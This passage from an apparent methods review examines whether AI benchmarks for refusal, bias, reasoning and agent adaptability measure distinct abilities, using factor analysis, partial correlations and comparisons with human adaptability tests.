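| Same label, any safety | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning again look alike, since allowing for separate abilities helps less between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks than it does among reasoning benchmarks. The confidence intervals around these figures are mostly only about 0.002 wide, but they come from resampling questions, not models. Other questions of the same kind would therefore give similar results, but another set of models might not.

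The two analyses sometimes conflict. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, have a fairly high rank correlation of 0.57 but a ΔAUC of 0.063. This may be because a shared ability requires the distances between models to match on both benchmarks, while rank correlation depends only on their order.

Refusal and over-refusal tests separated most clearly, with an average rank correlation of −0.42. This is partly a result of how the tests are scored. A model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal, so a single tendency to refuse would push the scores in opposite directions. A shared ability cannot represent an inverse relation, so even two perfectly mirrored tests would have a large ΔAUC. But −0.42 is far from −1, which suggests that the two groups of tests do more than measure the same tendency in opposite directions.

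Adaptability tests contain a similar opposition. In ToolMaze, an agent that gives up easily would do badly on the 300 tasks with another route to the goal and well on the 100 without one. Scoring the two sets separately would show whether agents that do better on one do worse on the other, which an average would hide.

The question-level test would also suit AGNI. A tester could check whether one ability predicts success on ordinary and changed tasks as well as two abilities do. As in the larger study proposed earlier, the changed tasks should not be copies of the ordinary ones. The tester would need the result of every attempt, not only the averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such results, partly because researchers can use them to check whether a score reflects the intended ability or artefacts such as formatting.

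### Scoring format as method variance

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a real trait, a model's gender score on one benchmark should correlate with its gender score on another. Desai and colleagues found that scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher.

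They then tried to predict how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the pair shares a concept and whether it shares a scoring format.

| How they sorted the formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free answer with exact matching, free answer with an AI judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
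| AI judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did when the benchmarks were sorted into three formats. Sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement when the formats were reduced to two, with and without an AI judge.

The 0.526 is less convincing than it looks, because nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use an AI judge and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks does. Of the 190 possible pairs, only 35 share a format or a concept but not both. Nineteen of those involve a single benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SGBench. The other 16 pair reasoning with comprehension, and capability labels were already hard to tell apart. The first row of the table is better supported, since the reasoning benchmarks are split evenly between multiple choice and free answers.

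Desai and colleagues also replaced the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B on the four benchmarks where they could, and the format result hardly changed. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but judging and refusal still overlap.

AGNI grades agents' attempts with fixed scripts. To isolate the effect of scoring, a tester could also give the same recorded attempts to an AI judge and correlate both sets of scores with other adaptability tests. The agents would not need to run again, and any difference would have to come from the scoring.

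### The relabelling test

These averages describe groups. To check a single benchmark, Desai and colleagues ask whether it would fit better under a different label. Their relabelling statistic is

average |correlation| with the proposed group − average |correlation| with the current group

The bars mean we ignore the sign of each correlation. Suppose a bias test correlates at 0.50, −0.30 and 0.40 with three reasoning tests, and at 0.10 and −0.30 with two other bias tests. Ignoring signs, the averages are 0.40 and 0.20. The statistic is the difference between them, 0.20, which favours calling it a reasoning test.

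They applied this to BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't include this information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. For BBQ's accuracy score, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

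Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) supports the result with another method. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to 16 benchmarks without giving the software each benchmark's purpose. The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. BBQ correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at −0.06 with safety. BBQ's own questions helped to define those abilities, but BBQ was only one of the 16 benchmarks.

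The statistic is only a comparison, so a benchmark can get a positive value because the benchmarks in its current group agree poorly with one another. Bias benchmarks do agree poorly, so even a modest correlation with reasoning may be enough to produce a positive value. Earlier research had already linked BBQ to reasoning, but Desai and colleagues tested whether DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, belongs with knowledge because they had seen a strong correlation in the same data. The statistic was 0.14 with a p-value of 0.002, and that p-value is probably too optimistic for a hypothesis chosen this way. For contrast, they tried moving the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench into three capability groups, and the statistic was clearly negative each time, between −0.62 and −0.52.

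The AGNI correlations reported earlier are enough to try the test on adaptability. For each adaptation gap, the current group consists of the gaps in the other two task sets, and the proposed group consists of the base scores in those two sets.

| Adaptation gap | Average with other gaps | Average with other base scores | Relabelling statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-eval | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| TB-Lite | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
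| TB-2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.20 |

The ET-eval gap fits slightly better with ordinary competence, while the other two fit better with adaptability, but seven models are too few to be conclusive. Ignoring the signs of correlations also inflates their average in small samples, because positive and negative chance correlations no longer cancel out. With seven models, unrelated tests would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.33.

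### Related models are not independent observations

All these correlations treat each model as a separate case, as psychologists treat each person. But models from one developer often share training data and methods. If two such models both do well on two benchmarks, the second model adds little evidence that the benchmarks measure the same thing.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case, the Open LLM Leaderboard. It lists more than 4,000 models, but many are modified or merged versions of a few originals. Counting all the models as independent makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest model families.

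A standard formula from survey research gives a sense of the loss. If n related cases have an average correlation ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this to five models that classified the same software packages. Their answers correlated at about 0.52, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent models. The formula is for averages and is only a rough guide for correlations, but it can help in choosing models. With the same value of ρ, 30 models from five developers would be worth about 8 independent models, and 30 models from 15 developers about 20.

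Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families. They draw 31 times at random from their 31 families, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the statistic using every model in the families drawn. For the relabelling test, they repeat this 5,000 times and take the 95% interval from the spread of the results.

Their families are narrowly defined, however. Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 count as four families, although Alibaba made them all. The 53 models come from only 15 developers. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, warn that models from one developer "are not independent examinees", because they share training pipelines. If that is right, resampling by developer would be safer and would probably widen the intervals.

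AGNI's seven models come from five developers, and three of the models are from OpenAI. If developers were resampled, about a third of the resamples would contain no OpenAI model. Without those three models, the agreement between the adaptation gaps in ET-eval and TB-Lite falls from 0.71 to 0.40, while the agreement between ET-eval and TB-2 rises from 0.57 to 0.80. Five developers are too few for resampling to give a dependable interval, so reporting results like these with each developer left out in turn would be more honest.

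### Concepts whose parts need not agree

Researchers who look for convergent evidence assume that a trait shows up in all its measures, but some useful scores do not work that way. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and nobody would reject it just because two of the signs were weakly correlated.

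HarmBench, one of the refusal benchmarks, seems to measure a mix of partly separate abilities. Stewart and colleagues analysed the answers of 81 models to 398 of its prompts, which include direct harmful requests, harmful requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with three separate abilities predicted held-out answers better than any with a single ability. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a text depends mostly on what a model has memorised and much less on whether it recognises harm.

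The single score also produced misleading differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. When the models were matched separately on each type of prompt, the groups differed on only one. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate matching may have removed some real differences, but the drop from 13 to one is large.

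Adaptability may be a composite too. An agent could cope well with some of AGNI's four kinds of change, such as altered tools, and badly with others, such as new restrictions. If so, a low correlation between the four would not count against the test, but the tester would have to show that they cover the changes that matter in deployment and justify the weight given to each. Two tests of the same part should still agree. If a tester calls adaptability a composite only after its measures fail to correlate, the claim cannot be disproved.

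### From single answers to agents

Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tasks, in which a model receives one prompt and gives one answer. They allowed five tokens for a multiple-choice answer and 200 for longer answers. In this format, a model cannot notice a failed action and try something else, so their figures cannot show how strongly adaptability tests would correlate with one another.

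Their main results held up across generations of models. When they split the 53 models by release date, at October 2024, eight of nine results appeared in both halves. The ninth, for OR-Bench, was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear. They did not adjust the scores for general capability, which may be why so many capability benchmarks agree.

Cost is a larger obstacle for agents. The whole single-turn study took about 1,050 hours on H200 GPUs. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest listed run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $17,332. At that price, testing 53 models on that benchmark would cost about $920,000. Most models would cost less per run, but a convergent check needs several benchmarks and repeated runs of each.

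## Telling adaptability apart from general capability

Desai and colleagues found that knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as reasoning tests agreed with each other. Adaptability tests could easily show the same pattern. When nearly every benchmark correlates positively with every other, two adaptability tests will agree even if neither measures adaptability. A tester therefore has to show that they agree more closely than general capability alone would explain.

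### One factor behind many benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. In its simplest form there is one factor:

score = loading × factor + specific part

Each test has a loading, which is the correlation between that test and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The specific part is whatever the test does not share with the others, including random error. If two tests share only this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

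Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to 156 language models and ten standard benchmarks and needed only one factor. Its loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. The factor accounts for 75% of the total variance, calculated as the average of the ten squared loadings. Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, which give agents tasks with many steps, had loadings of 0.834 and 0.818, in the same range as the other eight benchmarks.

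Such a dimension is usually called the general capability factor. If a new adaptability test has a loading of 0.85 on this factor, and GPQA Diamond has a loading of 0.943, the two should correlate at 0.85 × 0.943, or 0.80, even though nobody would consider GPQA Diamond, a science test, a measure of adaptability. A correlation of 0.80 with another adaptability test would therefore be no better evidence that the new test measures adaptability.

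### Removing general capability from a correlation

Partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of equal general capability. If r_AB is the correlation between tests A and B, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with general capability, the formula is

(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that general capability alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result to the variance that remains. If two adaptability tests correlate at 0.80 and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability, general capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. Subtracting this from 0.80 leaves 0.0775, and dividing by 0.2775 (1 − 0.7225) gives 0.28.

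The drop from 0.80 to 0.28 matters when a developer compares two agents. If scores follow a normal distribution, the two tests will rank a random pair of agents in the same order about 80% of the time. For two agents with the same general capability, that falls to 59%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A partial correlation is also easy to get wrong, because ordinary amounts of measurement error can determine whether the tests seem to share anything beyond general capability. Random error in the measure of general capability makes the formula subtract too little. If that measure has a reliability of 0.90, correcting for the error raises its correlation with each test to about 0.90 and lowers the partial correlation from 0.28 to −0.01. Random error in the adaptability tests instead makes the partial correlation too low. If those tests have reliabilities of 0.90 and the measure of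 general capability is perfect, correcting for the error raises the partial correlation from 0.28 to 0.44.

The choice of benchmarks in the general measure also matters. If they include agent tasks that already reward recovering from obstacles, subtracting the general measure removes some adaptability from the scores. If they are all quizzes, skill with tools stays in the scores and can be mistaken for adaptability.

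Finally, it takes many models to detect the small correlations that remain after controlling for general capability. A partial correlation of 0.28 is statistically significant only with about 51 or more independent models, and a study needs about 100 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of the agent tests described earlier has been run on nearly that many.

### A card-sorting test for language models

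Haznitrama and colleagues also built a benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people. One is a set of pattern puzzles. In another, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to keep track of which ones are worth opening. The third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, comes closest to measuring adaptability.

In the card-sorting test, the player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The player isn't told which rule applies but learns after each choice whether it was correct. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without notice. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth rule, and the player has to complete eight rules within 96 guesses. Each completed rule scores five divided by the number of guesses it took, so a rule completed in six guesses scores 0.83, and an unfinished rule scores zero. The prompt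 includes a warning that a wrong answer may mean the rule has changed. As in some of the agent tests, the model is therefore told that changes can happen but not when.

The benchmark also measures separately how often a model follows a disproved rule and how often it loses the right rule after finding it. A single adaptability score would mix these two failures, which need different remedies. On the hard text version, GLM-4.5V followed a disproved rule on 68% of the turns where feedback had ruled one out, but it never lost the right rule once it had found it. Qwen3-VL-235B followed a disproved rule on 51% of such turns, and it also answered wrongly on 48% of turns after finding the right rule.

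Across ten models, the average score on the three NeuroCognition tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues present this as validation of the tests, and also conclude that the tests measure abilities beyond general capability. The correlation supports the first claim but, if anything, counts against the second.

The convergent check for card sorting compared it with LLM Task Interference, a test of how models cope when a conversation switches from one task to another. The correlation was only 0.24. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute this to the tests' different demands, since Task Interference has one switch per item and card sorting has many. They may be right, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76. The result also depends on GLM-4.5V, which came last on Task Interference by a wide margin. Without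 it, the published scores correlate at −0.19.

Those scores also allow a small version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison, because the models did both card sorting and box search in text and in images. On the hard versions, the correlations across the ten models are:

| Pair of scores | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting in text, card sorting in images | Trait | 0.63 |
| Card sorting in text, box search in text | Method | 0.87 |
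| Card sorting in images, box search in images | Method | 0.79 |
| Card sorting in images, box search in text | Neither | 0.61 |

Card sorting therefore fails Campbell and Fiske's third requirement, because its scores agree more closely with box search scores in the same format than with card sorting scores in the other format. Its text and image scores agree hardly more than two scores that share neither trait nor method do.

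Even these correlations come mostly from three models that did very badly at card sorting in text. The other seven scored between 0.754 and 0.825. Among those seven, the correlation of 0.63 falls to −0.02 and the correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.15. Human players averaged 0.79 on the same version, or 0.83 when they could see their past moves, so the seven models perform about as well as people. The differences among the seven models are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The test can therefore show whether a model can switch rules at all, but not which of the capable models does it best.

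The analysis that found a single factor across 156 models did not include card sorting among its ten benchmarks, so it does not show whether card sorting measures a separate ability. Running the text version on a few dozen of those models would show how heavily card sorting loads on the general factor and how much of its reliable variance that factor leaves unexplained.

### Two tests of whether economic benchmarks are distinct

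Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, a separate work from the ToolMaze study, asks the same question about economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with many steps. The data come from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu used twelve benchmarks, four of them economic:

- GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work
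- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal
- τ³-Banking, in which an agent handles banking requests
- τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated customer

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.

The first test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. The twelve benchmarks were standardised, so their total variance is 12, and an eigenvalue is the amount of that variance one factor accounts for. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of those from random data of the same size. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first factor was kept. The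 result was the same after an adjustment for release date, so there was no separate economic factor.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. If adaptability tests formed a group that also included a knowledge test, a tester would have trouble explaining why the knowledge test belonged there. Zhu treats the pattern as exploratory.

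The second test is predictive and asks whether several factors predict an economic benchmark better than a single average does. For each economic benchmark in turn, the procedure is:

1. Set that benchmark's scores aside as the target, and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, summarise the other eleven benchmarks in two ways: as one average and as three factors.
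3. Fit one prediction rule to the average and another to the three factors.
4. Use both rules to predict the target scores of the fifth group. Repeat until each group has had its turn, then compare the errors.

With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, the average explained 77% of the variance in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

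The advantage reversed with learners based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data. Using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. However, these learners also predicted worse than ridge regression when given only the average, and 96 configurations are not many for fitting trees with several inputs. Both points make the ridge regression result more believable, though the analysis plan had no rule for which learner's result would count.

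A more serious limitation is that the three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by an average of 0.048, which is more than they improved predictions of the economic ones. Zhu therefore concludes that a single index misses some structure, which the economic benchmarks share without forming a distinct factor. If a tester finds that several factors predict an adaptability test better than one does, the result means little until the tester has checked whether the same is true of a vocabulary test.

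The structural test has the opposite weakness, because it could easily miss a real trait. In the earlier example, two adaptability tests each correlated at 0.85 with general capability. That leaves 0.2775 units of variance in each test, or at most about 0.56 in total, for a separate adaptability factor. Zhu's threshold was 1.57, so parallel analysis would not keep the factor even if the two tests shared all their remaining variance. Reaching the threshold would take at least six such tests. If a leaderboard adds only one or two adaptability tests, this analysis will almost certainly not find a separate adaptability factor, even if one exists.

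### Adjusting for release date and size

Taller children tend to know more words, mainly because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Among children of the same age, the relation is much weaker. Benchmark scores could correlate for a similar reason, since developers try to improve many abilities with every release. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variance in models' scores on the first factor.

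Suppose adaptability and knowledge had nothing in common except that both improved over time, and that this trend accounted for 60% of the variance in each. They would correlate at 0.60 across all models, but not at all among models released on the same day.

Date adjustment is meant to expose this. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line relating score to release date, replaced every score with its distance above or below the line, and repeated the factor analysis. In the three-factor solution, the first factor's share of common variance (the variance that the factors account for) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from no drop to a very large one. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

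The date adjustment also removes real progress that comes from newer training data and better training methods. If developers began training agents on broken tools in the spring, agents released in the summer would be more adaptable, and the adjustment would subtract that improvement as part of the trend. An adjusted score compares an agent with others of its time, so it is useful for choosing between current agents but can't show whether this year's agents adapt better than last year's.

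Adjusting for date also leaves some shared causes in place. A developer with more money and better engineers may lead its rivals on both knowledge and adaptability in the same month. The two abilities would still correlate after the adjustment, even if they were separate.

Model size is the other obvious thing to adjust for. Kearns did this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the differences between the actual scores and the curves across tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains. Zhu used release date because developers mostly do not publish the sizes of the leading commercial models.

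Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in his simplest model and 41% in his preferred model, which includes size. However, the preferred model also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve, and a version with the transformation but without size gave the same 41%. The transformation therefore seems to explain the drop. Zhu first attributed the drop to size and chose the 15-point threshold partly for that reason, then corrected the interpretation in an appendix but kept the threshold.

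In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Parallel analysis also kept five factors in Kearns's data but only one in Zhu's, perhaps because Kearns's sample of thousands can reveal much weaker factors. A result such as "one factor explains 75%" is therefore a poor guide to how much variance is left for adaptability to explain.

### A creativity factor that survives an adjustment

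Researchers have tried to separate creativity from reasoning in a similar way. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) grouped 67 sets of text tasks into six areas, including brainstorming, storytelling and humour, and tested 83 models. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six areas.

To check whether this factor was only reasoning ability, they used a puzzle with letters. The model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way, in an alphabet whose order has been shuffled. They subtracted from each area's scores whatever performance on this puzzle could predict, and then recalculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a group of tests hangs together. For k standardised tests with an average correlation of r, alpha is

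k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, which for six areas means that the average correlation fell from about 0.80 to about 0.63. Beaty and colleagues conclude that the creativity factor is related to reasoning but separable from it.

The adjustment was weak, though. The puzzle correlated at 0.55 with overall creativity, so subtracting it removes only about 30% of the variance (0.55 squared). A factor this dominant would probably remain after the adjustment even if it were general capability. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, correlated higher, at 0.62. A better check would subtract a general factor based on many benchmarks, like the one from the 156 models. An adaptability test would also look distinct from general capability if its makers adjusted for just one loosely related puzzle.

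In an experiment, Beaty and colleagues told 18 models either to be creative or to be effective, and they switched extended reasoning on or off in ten other models. They measured each effect in standard deviations of the score change across models. The instruction to be creative raised creativity scores by 1.40 on this scale, and extended reasoning raised them by 0.34. This suggests that the scores depend on something more specific than extra reasoning. But the scoring rewarded novel and varied answers, which is roughly what the models were told to produce, so following instructions could explain much of the larger effect. The same objection would apply to an adaptability study that told agents to check their assumptions.

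They also compared 80 models with 201 people on five creative tasks and found that the models performed more uniformly across tasks than the people did. This may be because a single training run improves many skills at once, while people practise them separately. Whatever the reason, two abilities that are distinct in people may not be distinct in language models.

### What would separate the two explanations

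One possible explanation is that adaptability is the same thing as general capability. Noticing that a folder is read-only, working out why and finding a way around it is ordinary problem solving, so a model that solves other problems well should also solve this one. This explanation is simple, and it fits both the single factor in the two leaderboard studies and the close match between AGNI's scores on base and changed tasks.

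Adaptability may be a separate ability that has improved alongside the others. Zhu notes that strong positive correlations are as consistent with several capabilities improving together as with a single capability. Even when general capability predicts adaptability well, the remaining differences can matter. With a correlation of 0.85, the typical error in predicting an agent's adaptability is about 0.53 standard deviations. If adaptability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that error is more than 10 points, enough to change which agent a customer should choose.

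More leaderboard correlations of the usual kind will not decide between these explanations, because both predict that the correlations will be high. They make different predictions about the following data:

| Data | If adaptability is general capability | If adaptability is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Two adaptability tests, given to models of equal general capability from the same few months | The tests rank the models differently, apart from chance | The tests rank the models similarly |
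| Predictions of one adaptability test from general capability plus a second test | A second adaptability test helps no more than any other agent test | A second adaptability test helps more |
| Training on hidden changes | Other abilities improve about as much | Adaptability improves much more, including on tests from other teams |
| Saved versions of one model during training | Adaptability and general capability rise together | Some stages of training raise one without the other |

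The first two rows need many models and very repeatable tests. In the earlier example, general capability alone explains 72% of the variance in scores on an adaptability test, and adding a second adaptability test raises this to only 74%. The tester would have to show that adding a different kind of agent test instead, such as one on booking meetings, raises it by less. The two adaptability tests should also come from different teams and use different methods, because otherwise a shared harness could account for the extra two points. This comparison isn't possible with Zhu's data because none of the twelve benchmarks was designed to measure adaptability.

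Training experiments need fewer models. The experiment that trained models on AGNI's changed tasks suggests that adaptability is separate from general capability, although all the changes came from one pipeline. Also testing the trained models on standard benchmarks would show whether practice on hidden changes improved anything besides adaptability. Comparing saved versions of a model would require no new training, but developers would have to give testers access to models they normally keep private.

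## Tests of adaptability in people

Psychologists have compared tests of adaptability for decades and, unlike developers of AI agents, can test hundreds of unrelated participants. Results have agreed well between tests that closely resemble each other but poorly between most others.

### Eight kinds of adaptive performance

Much of this research goes back to *Adaptability in the Workplace*, in which Pulakos and colleagues (2000) studied adaptive performance, meaning how well people change their behaviour to meet new demands. They divided it into eight kinds:

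1. Handling emergencies
2. Handling work stress
3. Solving problems creatively
4. Dealing with uncertain or unpredictable situations
5. Learning new tasks, technologies and procedures
6. Adjusting to other people
7. Adjusting to other cultures
8. Adjusting to physical demands

Their 68-item questionnaire, the Job Adaptability Inventory, originally measured how much of each kind of adaptability a job requires. In a 2002 version, military personnel rated themselves and supervisors rated them. Other researchers have since reduced the eight kinds to five or two, so psychologists do not agree on how many kinds of adaptability there are.

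Researchers now mainly use three methods: self-ratings, supervisor ratings and tasks that change without warning. Self-ratings are quick and can cover many kinds of adaptability, but people may overrate themselves. Supervisors see real work, but friendships and conflicts can affect their judgement. (Observers also rate job candidates during assessment-centre exercises.) In the changing tasks, an experimenter alters the rules partway through and records how performance responds. This method is the closest to the agent tests, but it takes longer and covers only one or two of the eight kinds of adaptability.

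*Measuring adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in (becoming) healthcare professionals* (Hissink, Pelgrim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 instruments from many professions. Twelve are self-ratings, one is for supervisors, and none changes a task partway through. Seven of the others derive directly from the Job Adaptability Inventory and two more indirectly, and some reuse nearly identical items. Scores from two such questionnaires would probably agree even if neither measured something important, much as results from AGNI's three task sets could agree because the sets share a pipeline. Hissink and colleagues rated the evidence for validity as strong for ten instruments, moderate for four and limited for five. These ratings describe how much evidence the developers supplied, so a "strong" rating does not mean that an instrument's scores agree with those from a different kind of test.

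### Self-ratings against a task that changes

Stasielowicz (2024), in *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance*, compared two of the methods in the same 258 people. Participants first rated themselves on 18 statements, 12 about tasks (such as making good decisions in emergencies) and six about dealing with people. They then played a new bank employee who estimates the potential of shares on a scale from 0 to 30. Each share came with a credit rating and a profit figure, both from 1 to 4. For the first 64 shares, the correct answer was

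4 × rating + 6 × profit − 10

and for the next 64 it was

6 × rating + 4 × profit − 10

Participants never saw the formulas, but they learned the correct answer after each estimate. They were told that the indicators could become more or less reliable, but not when. A share with a rating of 3 and a profit of 2 was worth 14 before the change and 16 after it. Someone who had mastered the first formula and kept using it would have been off by 2.5 points on average.

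The average error was 3.27 points in the first block of 16 shares and fell with practice. The change immediately raised it to 1.45 points above what the earlier trend predicted, but it fell again as people recovered.

Self-rated adaptability on tasks correlated only weakly with errors after the change, at −0.17 (95% interval −0.28 to −0.05). A negative correlation is expected, since adaptable people should make fewer errors, but the self-ratings account for only about 3% of the variance in errors. Unreliable measurement explains little of this weakness. The self-ratings had a reliability of 0.82, and even if the task's reliability were as low as 0.70, Spearman's correction would strengthen the correlation only to −0.22. The two parts of the questionnaire correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.35, although one was about tasks and the other about people.

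This is weak evidence that the two methods measure one trait, but the comparison was not ideal. Stasielowicz notes that the share task mostly involves learning a new rule, while the questionnaire also covers emergencies and other situations. The average error after the change also depends on ordinary skill at the task. The analysis excluded 49 people who did worse at the end of the first half than at the start. This ensured that everyone had learned something before the change, but it probably also made the participants more alike, which may have lowered the correlation.

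Research on cognitive flexibility, the ability to adjust one's thinking and behaviour when demands change, suggests that the weak agreement was not due to chance. In *Same room*, Howlett, Wewege and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 21 articles that compared self-ratings with task scores in healthy adults. The pooled correlation was 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.10. One questionnaire may be weakly correlated (0.19) with the Trail Making Test, in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order. Howlett and colleagues conclude that the overall correlation is too weak to treat self-ratings and task scores as measures of the same construct.

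Both kinds of test could still be useful. A questionnaire asks what someone usually does in daily life, whereas a task records what the person can do in a few minutes when asked to try. But a tester can't assume that two tasks will agree with each other just because both are objective. *Remediating cognitive inflexibility in obsessive compulsive disorder and anorexia nervosa*, a clinical study, found no correlations among two flexibility tasks and a questionnaire.

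### Exploring systems with unknown rules

Tests of complex problem solving have agreed better with one another. In these tests, a person explores a simulated system with unknown rules and then tries to steer it to a goal, much as an agent does in ARC-AGI-3. The rules usually stay the same, so the tests measure how well people discover rules more than how well they give up rules that no longer hold.

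The early tests were long, realistic simulations of tasks such as running a factory, and their results did not agree well. *Assessment of Problem Solving Skills by means of Multiple Complex Systems* (Fischer, 2015) describes Süß's comparison of three of them. The simulations correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.38, but with fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) at 0.35 to 0.46. When Süß controlled for reasoning and for knowledge of each simulation, the correlations between simulations fell to between 0.04 and 0.15. As with the social intelligence test that Campbell and Fiske criticised, there was little evidence that the simulations measured a separate trait.

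Researchers then replaced the single long simulation with many short ones. Greiff, Fischer and colleagues (2013), in *A multitrait-multimethod study of assessment instruments for Complex Problem Solving*, gave three such tests to 339 German university students:

- MicroDYN has ten small systems, such as a handball team whose motivation and strength depend on three kinds of training. The student has three minutes to explore each system and draw a diagram of what affects what, then 90 seconds to reach given target values.
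- The Genetics Lab has 12 invented creatures, and the student has to find out how their genes affect their features.
- MicroFIN has two systems that switch between distinct states. One is a virtual pet, and the other is a pair of people who exchange gifts.

Each test gives students separate scores for knowledge (how well they worked out the rules) and control (how well they reached the goal).

Greiff and colleagues chose MicroDYN as the reference and asked how much of the reliable variance in the other two tests went along with it. They call this share consistency:

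consistency = trait loading² / (trait loading² + method loading²)

One group of Genetics Lab items had a trait loading of 0.59 and a method loading of 0.71, which gives a consistency of 0.41. The square root of this, 0.64, is how strongly those items would correlate with MicroDYN if neither contained random error. Across the Genetics Lab, consistency ranged from 0.41 to 0.60, so these correlations would range from 0.64 to 0.77.

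For MicroFIN, consistency ranged from 0.11 to 0.97, but the highest figure is misleading. It comes from a question for which trait and method together explained only 3% of the variance, and almost all the rest was error. A high consistency therefore means little unless the reliability is also reasonable.

The students also took a reasoning test based on visual patterns. Reasoning correlated with MicroDYN knowledge and control at about 0.5, which is lower than the correlations between MicroDYN and the Genetics Lab. By this comparison, complex problem solving differed from reasoning. Knowledge and control were much harder to separate, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.93 once reasoning was held constant.

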